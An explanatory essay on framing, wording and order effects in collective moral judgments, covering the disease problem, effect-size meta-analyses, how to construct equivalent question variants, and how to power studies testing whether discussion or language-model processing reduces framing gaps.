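# Sensitivity of collective moral judgments to question wording, framing and order

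## Wording, framing and order effects, and what it means to refine a group's opinion

A collective moral judgment is the answer a group gives, through a survey, vote or discussion, to a question about what is right or fair. Rewording the question can change the answer even if the facts stay the same. The standard example is a problem about a disease outbreak, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

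### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) surveyed students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia using a brief classroom questionnaire. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, while another group of 155 read the same cover story with the programmes described in terms of deaths.

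| Version | Programme | Outcome | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A | "200 people will be saved" | 72% |
| Lives saved | B | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths | C | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| Deaths | D | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme described differently. B and D are also the same, since a one-third chance of saving everyone is a one-third chance that nobody dies. Unless the wording itself matters morally, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

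Each student saw only one version, so no student contradicted himself. The group's answers were inconsistent, because 72 percent chose the sure programme under one description and only 22 percent chose it under the other. The framing gap is the difference between the shares that choose the same option under two versions of a question, which here is 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and in physicians.

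Their explanation turns on gains and losses. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman's alternative, prospect theory, changes this in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and they multiply those values by decision weights, which rise with probability but are not probabilities. A prospect that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are, is then worth

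w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y)

where v gives the value of an outcome and w the weight. The value curve flattens in both directions, so each further life saved adds less than the one before, and so does each further death.

A made-up curve shows how this produces the reversal. Readers of the "saved" version start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while readers of the "die" version start from no deaths and count deaths as losses. If gains and losses both grow with the square root of the number of lives, and the weights equal the probabilities, then saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure programme scores higher. In the "die" version, losing 400 people for certain is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble scores higher.

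### Equivalency frames, emphasis frames and order effects

The two versions of the disease problem are equivalency frames, which are different descriptions of the same facts. Similarly, a medical treatment with a 20% mortality rate within five years has an 80% survival rate after five years, and people accept it more readily when they are told the survival rate. Critics dispute whether particular pairs of wordings really convey the same information, but if a pair does, a difference in the answers cannot come from a difference in what is being judged.

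An emphasis frame, by contrast, stresses one relevant consideration over others. Suppose a city has to decide whether a hate group may hold a rally. One description presents the decision as a matter of free speech, another as a matter of public safety. Neither description is false, but they are not equivalent, because only the second mentions a risk of violence. This makes a shift in support harder to fault, since someone who had overlooked that risk may have good reason to change her mind. The shift looks worse if everyone already knew of both considerations and their verdict still depended on which one the questioner mentioned.

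An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order in which cases, questions or options appear. The usual examples come from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Respondents who have just condemned the push may judge the turn more harshly than respondents who read about the turn first, even though both groups read the same description of it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) traces findings of this kind back to work by Petrinovich and O'Neill in 1996.

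### Why answers move

People seldom have in mind everything they believe about a question when they answer it. They draw on what they can recall in a few seconds, and the way a question is described makes some considerations easier to recall than others. For example, a respondent might value free speech and also fear street violence. A question that mentions public safety need not teach her anything new, but it brings her fear of violence to mind sooner and gives it more weight in her answer than if the question had mentioned only the right to speak. Order can have an effect in the same way, because a case she judged a minute ago is still fresh in her mind, along with the principle she used to judge it.

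Many people also have no existing view on the question. Few have considered how to weigh saving 200 lives for certain against a gamble on saving all 600, so they form an opinion when asked, largely from the material in the question. They may answer sincerely, yet a different version would have led them to a different answer. Wording has less effect on people who settled their view long ago, as many have on capital punishment. Where people form their opinions from the question, there is some reason to hope that reflection or discussion will help, because either could raise considerations that a single description left out. Both could also fail to do so if everyone involved has read the same description and reasons from it.

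### How large the effect usually is

The disease problem is an extreme case. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral choice with a negative one, such as lives saved with lives lost, and the two had to have the same expected value. The disease problem asks which programme people favour, which is not quite the same as asking which is right, but McDonald and colleagues count it as moral because other people's lives are at stake.

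In most of the experiments, separate groups saw the two versions (a between-subjects design). The average effect across these experiments was d = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. This means that changing the description moved the average answer by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' answers vary.

This converts roughly into percentage points if we assume that people's leanings towards the sure option follow a bell curve and that everyone past a certain point on the curve chooses it. If opinion is close to evenly split, a d of 0.50 corresponds to about 60% choosing the sure option under one description and 40% under the other, a gap of 20 points. On the same assumptions, the original 50-point gap corresponds to a d of about 1.35, well over twice the average.

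Even the average is probably too high. Journals tend to publish striking results, and the published record contained fewer small studies with weak effects than would be expected by chance. McDonald and colleagues also found a suspicious cluster of studies along the threshold of statistical significance. They used a standard procedure to estimate the missing results and add them back. It added 93, and the average fell to d = 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28), or a framing gap of about 9 points in the rough conversion above. The procedure assumes that the record is lopsided because studies are missing, so 0.22 is not a final figure either. A fair estimate seems to be between about a fifth and a half of a standard deviation.

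It is less clear how far this carries over to other moral questions. In one comparison of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions with, say, a different catastrophe or a different number of lives, so the literature on framing and moral judgment is largely about one problem. The effect was d = 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for everything else. The modified versions showed about the same effect as the original, so the lower figure probably comes from the few dozen scenarios that resemble it least. The effect did not differ significantly between students and non-students, and it was almost identical in online and laboratory studies. It was 0.43 in scenarios without lives at stake and 0.51 in those with them, a difference that could be chance.

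A gap between two groups also doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer if the wording changed. A 2016 meta-analysis by Demaree-Cotton concluded from such gaps that roughly 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the frame changes. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference, and the disease problem shows why. Its 50-point gap would arise if half the students would switch from the sure programme to the gamble and none would switch the other way. It would also arise if 72% would switch to the gamble and 22% would switch to the sure programme, leaving only 6% unmoved. The gap measures a group's net movement, which is often what matters for a collective judgment because the group's total decides the outcome.

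### Raw opinion, refinement and the question to test

Framing effects matter for moral judgment because they reveal error even when nobody knows the correct answer. As McDonald and colleagues present the argument, if a way of forming judgments gives contrary verdicts on two equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict must be mistaken, and a process that does this often enough is unreliable. How often is too often depends on the stakes, and no experiment can settle that threshold.

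The students in 1981 gave raw opinion, meaning the answers people give to a moral question without organised reflection, discussion or expert help. A refinement is any step meant to improve raw opinion before someone uses it. In individual reflection, each person thinks again alone, perhaps writing down reasons first. Expert judgment comes from people with relevant training, such as moral philosophers. In group discussion, members exchange arguments before they answer, often with briefing papers and a facilitator. In language-model processing, an AI system either judges the question itself or condenses what people said into a summary or a joint statement. The refined output is the resulting judgment, vote, ranking or statement.

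Governments and companies use such collective judgments. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, consulted 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about proposals in a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. The next month, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on how AI agents should act, in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked candidate responses to prompts on contested subjects, and a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, and acknowledged that its choice of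 prompts had shaped the feedback. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) expresses doubt that developers have meaningfully adopted such methods so far, though OpenAI's revisions show that public answers can affect the rules a model is meant to follow.

Anyone who relies on a refinement in such a setting would want to know whether it removes the influence of wording or merely passes it on. Stated exactly, the question is whether the framing gap is smaller after refinement than before. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of raw opinion that choose the same option under two equivalent versions of a question, and let r₁ and r₂ be the corresponding shares in the refined output. The refinement has made the judgment steadier if

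|r₁ − r₂| < |p₁ − p₂|

A group can change its opinion without refining it. Suppose discussion raised support for the sure programme from 72% to 90% among people who had read about lives saved, and from 22% to 40% among people who had read about deaths. Many people would have changed their minds, but the gap between the two groups would still be 50 points. If support had instead moved to 60% and 50%, the gap would have shrunk to 10 points, although the figures would not show which programme is better. A group can also have a small gap without judging well. A panel that always picked the first programme on the page would show no framing gap in the disease problem, but it would still pick that programme if it saved two people instead of 200.

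## Choosing changes that should not alter the answer

To test whether a refinement makes a judgment steadier, we need at least two versions of a question that should have the same answer. If the versions differ in a morally relevant way, it isn't a mistake to answer them differently, and a refinement that removed the difference might make the judgment worse.

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) gives the example of hearing a trolley story in a Scottish accent. Someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley should still think so, because the accent has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. A suitable variant of a question changes only details that are equally irrelevant to the verdict.

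The examples below all use one question, whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. A woman with a severe leg infection refuses an amputation. Two doctors agree that she understands her condition. Eighty percent of patients who have the operation survive, and almost nobody survives without it.

### Seven families of variants

| What changes | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
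| Gain or loss description | "80% of patients who have this operation survive" | "20% of patients who have this operation die" |
| Save or kill verbs | "To save her life, should the hospital override her refusal?" | "To prevent her death, should the hospital override her refusal?" |
| Affirmed or negated proposal | "The hospital should override the refusal" (agree or disagree) | "The hospital should not override the refusal" (agree or disagree) |
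| Order of cases | The refusal first, then a hospital that takes bone marrow from an unwilling donor | The unwilling donor first, then the refusal |
| Order of options | "Override the refusal, or respect it?" | "Respect the refusal, or override it?" |
| Narrator's point of view | "I am the surgeon on duty, and my patient refuses the operation" | "A surgeon is on duty, and her patient refuses the operation" |
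| Trivial detail | "The patient arrives on a Tuesday" | "The patient arrives on a Thursday" |

**Gain or loss.** The hospital pair describes a single treatment by either its good or its bad results, which psychologists call attribute framing. The disease problem instead asks people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. The main objections to these two kinds of pair are different.

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants a set of dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas worded in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers, although the outcomes were identical. Everyone knew that turning the trolley meant five would live and one would die, but more people agreed with turning it when the wording was about saving the five than when it was about killing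 the one. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a similar pair about a man on a pier who can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but only along a path where a fisherman is swimming. The researchers worded the question in terms of either people saved or people killed.

The hospital pair is milder, since only one life is at stake. A stronger version, "respecting the refusal would kill her", would not be acceptable because it describes the hospital as causing her death, and many people think killing a patient is worse than letting her die.

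**Affirmed or negated.** *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) introduces its test of language models with this same hospital question. The logic of "should" complicates this family of changes, which otherwise looks like the cleanest because the two proposals differ by only one word.

Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of the cases. Some participants read about turning the trolley, then about saving five dying people by giving a healthy person a brain scan that would kill him, and then about saving five by taking a healthy person's organs. Others read the cases in reverse. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with turning the trolley was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the other two cases hardly changed.

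These figures come from a reanalysis by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, which also reports the same one-sided pattern in a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues. In that experiment, 94% of people found turning the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, compared with 78% when they had just judged the push from the footbridge. Acceptance of the push barely changed, at 46% and 48%. An earlier case seems to matter mainly when people condemn it and would otherwise accept the case that follows. Wiegmann and colleagues also expected a stronger effect when the two cases are very similar.

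This affects which case to pair with the hospital question. If the paired case is something nobody minds, a test may find no order effect simply because there was no condemnation to carry over. The unwilling bone marrow donor is a better choice, because most people would presumably condemn the hospital and the case also depends on consent. But if most respondents already condemn overriding the refusal, then based on the pattern, answers should change little whichever case comes first.

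Reordering the options is probably the safest type of change. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, gives the example of a person who prefers policy A when the question is "A or B?" and policy B when it is "B or A?". No official could act on such a preference. Neither option should be marked as the default, because respondents may take a default as a recommendation.

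**Point of view and trivial detail.** For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite each one in eleven ways. Two rewrites changed the point of view. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's own vocabulary, and the other turned the narrator into "the main person". Three others were trivial edits that removed a sentence, changed a detail such as the weather, or added a short irrelevant sentence. The language models judging the conflicts changed their verdicts more often after a change in point of view than after a trivial edit.

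Point of view is also harder to defend as irrelevant. Some experiments change who acts as well as who tells the story. In a 2008 study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65% of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley when the bystander was "you", and 90% when he was "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is only a change of frame, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but nothing about John's. The hospital pair avoids this problem by making the surgeon a stranger in both versions. But a surgeon telling her own story has a motive to make herself look good, so a careful reader may trust her account a little less.

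Even changes to trivial details need some thought. Changing Tuesday to Thursday is safe, but changing noon to 3 a.m. may not be, because a surgeon has fewer colleagues to consult at night. Removing a sentence is riskier. Without the short sentence about the two doctors, for example, a reader can't tell whether the patient is competent to refuse.

### Wordings that only look equivalent

"80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent, since each is true if and only if the other is. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that a fair test also requires the two descriptions to be information-equivalent, meaning that a listener learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. In ordinary conversation, listeners often do learn something from that choice. When Sher and McKenzie asked people in 2006 to report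 a research team's record to a manager, those who had read about an impressive team were more likely to give its number of successes than those who had read about a poor one. A manager who hears "30 successes out of 50" therefore has some reason to think the speaker rates the team highly.

Leong and colleagues (2017) showed that such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. They described a basketball player as having "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. People who read "made" rated him as more valuable, and in a separate group, those who read "made" gave lower guesses for how often typical players scored. The researchers then gave a third group both of the player's percentages and one of those guesses. The same difference in ratings appeared, although nobody in this group had seen a one-sided description. In a further experiment, people who knew basketball well showed a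 much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical, but they were as susceptible as everyone else on a medical question.

In the hospital case, a respondent who reads "80% survive" might infer that the operation does better than most, and become more willing to impose it. Stating in both versions how the operation compares with others of its kind would leave little room for this inference. Another remedy is to tell respondents that a coin toss decided the wording. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim that their account explains the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described in the same way, so it is unclear why respondents would take the word "saved" as a recommendation of the sure programme in particular.

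In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel raised a separate objection to the disease problem. He argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure programme then saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so it would be sensible to prefer it only in the first. The blog Data Colada explains that Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly", which should make the effect disappear if he is right. In one of his experiments, the usual effect appeared among participants who took the number as a minimum, but not among those who took it as exact.

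Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, doubt that this explains their own results with philosophers and other academics. Participants familiar with such problems presumably know that the numbers are exact, but they showed framing effects as large as anyone's. Participants also answered a second, very similar problem with the opposite wording. If they were responding to what the words mean, the second problem should have shown the same pattern as the first, but the answers were closer to an even split. This second argument is less decisive, since respondents may repeat their earlier answer just to be consistent.

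McKenzie and colleagues add that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where it is implausible to read a sure gain as a minimum. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether the "at least" reading would make the choices rational even if people adopted it. Mandel's reading seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may well explain some people's answers. Adding "exactly" lengthens the question by only one word, so there is little reason to leave it out of a pair of gain and loss wordings.

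**"Should" and "should not".** Elkins and Chun note that "the hospital should override the refusal" and "the hospital should not override the refusal" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are if the hospital may do either. Someone who agrees with the first therefore can't consistently agree with the second. But someone who rejects the second has said only that overriding is not forbidden, and she may think it isn't required either.

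Suppose that of 100 people, 30 think the hospital must override the refusal, 30 think it must not, and 40 think either course is acceptable. If they answer consistently, 30 agree with "should override", and 70 disagree with "should not override". A researcher who counts disagreement with the second statement as support for overriding will report 30% support under one wording and 70% under the other, a framing gap of 40 points, even though nobody has contradicted themselves.

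Elkins and Chun score answers this way and therefore treat the result as an upper limit on real endorsement. Only one of 198 hand-coded responses from language models explicitly judged the act permissible, so the loophole made little difference there. Human respondents may use it more often. A researcher can close the loophole by offering three answers (must, may and must not), or by pairing "it is permissible to override the refusal" with "it is not permissible to override the refusal", exactly one of which is true.

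The verdict word should stay fixed too. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had people judge 15 stories using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words are not obviously interchangeable, since a surgeon who overrides a patient's refusal in good faith may do something wrong without deserving blame.

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that if people judge each case as soon as they have read it, those who reach the hospital question second know something that those who reach it first do not. Reading about the unwilling donor might make a respondent realise how much she values consent, and she could rationally apply that insight to the next case. Horne and Livengood call this an updating effect, and reserve "genuine ordering effect" for differences that remain when people answer only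 after seeing everything. Even then, order can sometimes be evidence, since a smile followed by a frown suggests something different from the reverse.

Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything from a brief questionnaire that would justify changing their verdicts on trolley cases. He also points to a question about a general moral principle that he and Cushman asked after both cases. In their 2012 study, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' answers to that question, a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. Their later study did not reproduce the shift, so the reply rests mainly on the philosophers' expertise. It is of little help with ordinary respondents, who may never have thought about such cases. The safest design for them is to have everyone read all the cases before judging any, so that the groups have the same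 information and differ only in the order they receive it.

McKenzie and colleagues raise a broader objection, which would apply even to a perfectly matched pair. A respondent may value both the patient's choice and the patient's life without having decided exactly how to trade one against the other. Suppose she counts one point of respect for choice as worth between two and three points of health benefit. She will prefer an option that scores 5 on choice and 5 on health to one that scores 4 and 6. But her values do not rank the first option against one that scores 4 and 7.5, so if the wording determines which of those she picks, neither answer is a mistake.

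This is a good reason not to accuse individual respondents of irrationality. It matters less for collective judgments, because somebody will act on them. If a hospital's policy would be to override patients' refusals after a survey with one wording but to respect them after a survey with the other, its patients' treatment would depend on how someone drafted a question, even if every respondent reasoned well.

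### Emphasis frames

Emphasis frames need a different standard because they give people reasons. One version of the hospital question might emphasize a patient's right to decide what happens to her body, and another a surgeon's duty to preserve life. Druckman cites experiments by Nelson, Oxley and colleagues in which people consciously weighed such considerations rather than just following whichever came to mind most easily. He thinks question order often belongs in this category too, since an earlier question can remind people of a principle such as evenhandedness.

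Some pairs of questions treated as rewordings are about different things. Americans are more willing to support government help for "poor people" than for "people on welfare". Some scholars treat this as a pure wording effect, but Druckman points out that many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups. Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites, which they designed as attempts at persuasion, have a similar problem. If a narrator adds that the other person has "done this kind of thing before", the reader learns a new fact and may reasonably change her verdict.

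Under a workable standard for emphasis frames, raw opinion may differ between the two versions, but the gap should shrink once everyone has heard both considerations. A test of this should mention the patient's right and the surgeon's duty in both versions and vary only the prominence of each. Researchers should keep the results separate from those for equivalency frames, because a combined average would mix changes that ought to have no effect with changes that may reasonably have one.

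### Raters and control variants

The person who writes a pair of variants is badly placed to judge whether they are equivalent, so other people should check. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers examine 100 of their rewritten dilemmas, using five yes-or-no questions for each. Both reviewers found that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed every check. The remaining problems were small, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

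This is a good result, but the reviewers checked only 100 rewrites. If they sampled at random, the true share of rewrites that distort the conflict could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or almost 900 in a collection of nearly 30,000. A study that uses only a dozen pairs can have raters check all of them.

The raters should not know which answer the researcher expects each version to encourage. They see the two versions side by side in random order and say whether either contains a fact the other lacks, and whether a reasonable person could cite the difference as a reason for a different verdict. For the hospital question, it would help to include raters who favour overriding the refusal and raters who oppose it, because each side is likely to notice wording that favours the other.

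Respondents can also rate whether two versions are equivalent. Kahneman came to think that decision makers should judge for themselves whether two problems are the same, after considering both. People agree on this less than he and Tversky supposed. In two experiments that Frisch reported in 1993, only 69% and 47% of the people who had shown a framing effect in the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. In a recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants learned that a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. A pie chart showed that the results were the same, but just over half still thought it in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words. If half the respondents think the difference between two versions should matter, the researcher should revise the pair, or at least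 report their view next to the framing gap.

Raters can confirm that a variant preserves the moral content, but this doesn't show that the process under test responds to moral content at all. To test that, the researcher needs control variants, which change something morally relevant. In one control variant of the hospital case, the two doctors could find that the patient is delirious and doesn't understand what she is refusing, which should raise support for overriding her refusal. In another, the operation could give her a 5% chance of survival instead of 80%, which should lower support. The researcher should write down the expected direction of each change before collecting any answers.

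The best controls are those whose relevance hardly anyone disputes. Trolley cases are a poor source of controls because philosophers still argue about whether the difference between turning and pushing matters morally, so a process that treated the two alike would not obviously be at fault. People do respond to that difference. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of those who judged the turn first accepted it, but only 46% of them accepted the push, a much larger gap than the 16 points that order produced.

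Controls also help show whether discussion has made a group less sensitive to wording alone or less responsive to relevant facts as well. Suppose discussion cuts the framing gap on the hospital question from 20 points to 5. If news of the patient's delirium raises support for overriding the refusal by 40 points both before and after discussion, the group has become less sensitive to wording but responds as strongly as before to the delirium. If the effect of the delirium falls from 40 points to 10, both wording and delirium have a quarter of their earlier effect, perhaps because the group's members now follow a simple rule such as "always respect a refusal".

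### A checklist for building the variants

1. Write one base case, and change one thing at a time.
2. State every fact that bears on the verdict in every version, including how a treatment compares with the usual alternatives.
3. Write "exactly" before numbers in gain and loss pairs.
4. Keep the verdict word fixed, and offer "must", "may" and "must not" if any version contains a negation.
5. Have respondents read all the cases before they judge any of them.
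6. Put emphasis frames in a separate set, with the same considerations in both versions.
7. Have blind raters from both sides of the question compare each pair, and mix in some control variants to catch raters who approve everything.
8. Include at least one control variant that should raise support and one that should lower it, and record both predictions in advance.

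## Designing the comparison and measuring the difference

The simplest adequate test of whether refinement narrows the gap between two variants has four cells. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to one of the two wordings and, independently, to give either a raw or a refined judgment. The invented figures below show the share of participants who approve of overriding the patient's refusal in the hospital case, with group discussion as the refinement.

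| | "80% survive" | "20% die" | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judgment | p₁ = 62% | p₂ = 42% | 20 points |
| After discussion | r₁ = 70% | r₂ = 60% | 10 points |

The test concerns the difference between the two gaps:

D = (p₁ − p₂) − (r₁ − r₂)

Here D is 10 points. Statisticians call this kind of quantity an interaction because it measures how much the effect of one factor (the wording) depends on another (whether people discussed the case).

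A positive D usually means that refinement made the judgment steadier, but not if the gap changes sign. If discussion turned a 20-point gap in favour of the "survive" wording into a 20-point gap in favour of the "die" wording, D would be 40 points, yet the wording would matter as much as before. The researcher should therefore report both gaps alongside D.

Researchers should recruit everyone for the discussion first, then randomly assign half of them to answer without it. People who will give up a Saturday to discuss medical ethics probably differ from people who answer a two-minute survey, and wording may affect them less even before the discussion. Dropouts can also make the groups differ, so researchers should try to collect a final answer from everyone assigned to discuss, including those who left early.

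Researchers also have to choose where the wording appears. If it runs through the briefing papers, the discussion and the final ballot, the test shows whether a group can recover from a one-sided description. If it appears only on the ballot, after a neutral discussion, the test shows whether discussion protects people from a one-sided question later. Either design is reasonable, but researchers shouldn't average the results of the two.

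When the wording stays in use throughout the discussion, everyone in a group needs to have read the same version (a same-frame group). Otherwise the group's joint decision doesn't fit in either column of the table. In a mixed-frame group, members have read different versions and may learn of the other description from each other. Mixed-frame discussion is therefore a different refinement, which the researcher can test as an extra condition.

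### Why one wording is not enough

Organisers of deliberative events often ask participants the same question before and after. In the example, an organiser who used only the "survive" wording would see approval rise from 62% to 70%. The organiser could not tell from this whether the framing gap had changed, because approval under the "die" wording might have ended at 70%, which would remove the gap, or at 40%, which would widen it to 30 points.

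Rearranging the formula shows what is missing:

D = (r₂ − p₂) − (r₁ − p₁)

D is the rise in approval under one wording minus the rise under the other, here 18 − 8 = 10. A survey that uses only one wording measures just one of the two rises, however many people take part.

### Comparing different people, or the same people twice

Each participant should normally see only one wording, because people who see both may repeat their first answer, which hides the effect of the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who crossed wording with an instruction to reflect, measured the framing effect on each person's first problem and used the second to study order. Showing people both wordings is useful for finding out how many individuals change their answer, and it helps to leave a few weeks between the two versions.

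Raw and refined judgments are easier to collect from the same person, who can answer once before the discussion and once after it. In this mixed design, wording varies between people and refinement varies within them. Each person is compared with herself, so lasting differences between people no longer blur the result. In the simulations in *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?* (Sommet, Weissman and colleagues, 2022), a mixed design raised statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect, by 75% without extra participants.

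However, a participant's first answer may affect her second. If she has committed herself on paper, she may defend that answer in the discussion and carry the effect of the wording into the refined judgment. To check for this, researchers can question only half of the participants beforehand and see whether the final gap between wordings is similar in both halves.

### How many people the test needs

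The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth that arises from the luck of sampling. With n people in each of four separate cells, the standard error of D is

SE(D) = √( [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂) + r₁(1−r₁) + r₂(1−r₂)] / n )

For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the true value of D must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% chance of passing it. Solving for n gives

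n = 2.8² × [sum of the four p(1−p) terms] / D²

In the example, the four terms add up to about 0.93 and D² is 0.01, so the researcher needs about 730 people per cell, or 2,920 in all.

A survey of raw opinion would need about 94 people per wording to detect the 20-point raw gap, so testing the refinement takes more than 15 times as many people in total. D is half the size of the raw gap, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. D also contains the sampling error of four percentages instead of two.

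A refinement's effect is easier to detect when it removes more of the gap. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, report that a study needs four times the original sample to show that an effect has disappeared. According to Data Colada, it needs eight times the original sample if the effect falls by 70%. Schweizer and Köppel warn against concluding that interactions always need enormous samples, since a study can detect a complete reversal with comparatively few people. But the effect of a refinement that only reduces the influence of wording is harder to detect.

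Small studies also tend to overestimate the differences they detect. With 100 people per cell, the chance of detecting the 10-point difference is about 18%, and the studies that detected it would report a difference of about 24 points on average, more than the whole raw gap. Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives a worse case. If a study has 80% power to detect a main effect, it has 10% power to detect an interaction half that size, and its significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times the true size.

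Actual framing gaps may well be smaller than 20 points. The average effect in the moral framing literature, after correction for missing studies, corresponds to a gap of roughly 9 points. A researcher would need about 3,850 people per cell, or more than 15,000 in total, to show that a refinement halves a gap of that size.

With the mixed design, the original example needs about 365 people per wording, or 730 in all instead of 2,920, if people's answers before and after discussion correlate at 0.5. A researcher can also reduce the sample by choosing a pair of wordings that produced a large gap in a pilot study. However, the largest gaps in a pilot are partly due to chance and tend to shrink when measured again. The main study therefore needs its own raw cells, because in a comparison with the pilot this shrinkage would look like an effect of the refinement. A general claim about a refinement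 needs several pairs of wordings, since a single pair can be unusual.

### Groups and assemblies

These calculations assume that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's. That is plausible for people who reflect alone, but not for people who have just talked to each other. Members of a discussion group hear the same arguments from the same facilitator, and one persuasive member can sway the other seven, so eight answers from one group contain less information than eight answers from people who reflected alone.

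The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than strangers do, and 1 if every group is unanimous. In groups of m people, the variance of the overall percentage rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of eight and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.7. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* (Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts, 2015) covers medical trials that compare group therapy with individual treatment, and applies the design effect only to the patients treated in groups. Extending this method to four cells means multiplying only the refined terms by 1.7. This raises the sum from 0.93 to 1.24 and the required sample from 730 to about 975 people per cell, or 122 discussion groups under each wording.

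The value of ρ is largely guesswork. Roberts and colleagues consider 0.05 and 0.1 plausible, but they mention a group therapy trial with 30 estimates ranging from 0 to 0.26. People who argue about a question in a group and then answer it may be more alike than patients in the same therapy group. If ρ were 0.3, the required sample size would be about 1,470 per cell.

A survey response costs much less than a place in a discussion, so it may be worth surveying more raw respondents. With 2,000 raw respondents per wording and ρ back at 0.1, about 740 discussion participants per wording would be enough. Adding more raw respondents could not reduce that number below about 600, because the discussion groups' own sampling error would remain.

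The analysis must also treat the group as the unit. The simplest way is to enter the share of each group that approves as one observation, so that 976 people in 122 groups supply 122 numbers. With 730 people per cell and a ρ of 0.1, a test that ignored the groups would give a false positive about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In simulations of medical trials, Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018), in *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, found that ignoring even small correlations inflated the rate of false positives. They also cite advice to have at least eight groups, and preferably 16, to control that rate, but detecting a modest change in the gap takes many more.

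A citizens' assembly is the extreme case, because an assembly of 100 people that meets once and issues one recommendation provides only one observation of its collective output. Suppose one assembly works with the "survive" wording and recommends overriding the refusal, and another works with the "die" wording and recommends respecting it. The wording may have caused the difference, but the assemblies also had different members and perhaps different speakers, and a third assembly with the "survive" wording might have sided with the second. One assembly per wording is not enough to estimate how much assemblies vary by chance, because the usual formula divides by the number of assemblies per wording minus one, which here is zero.

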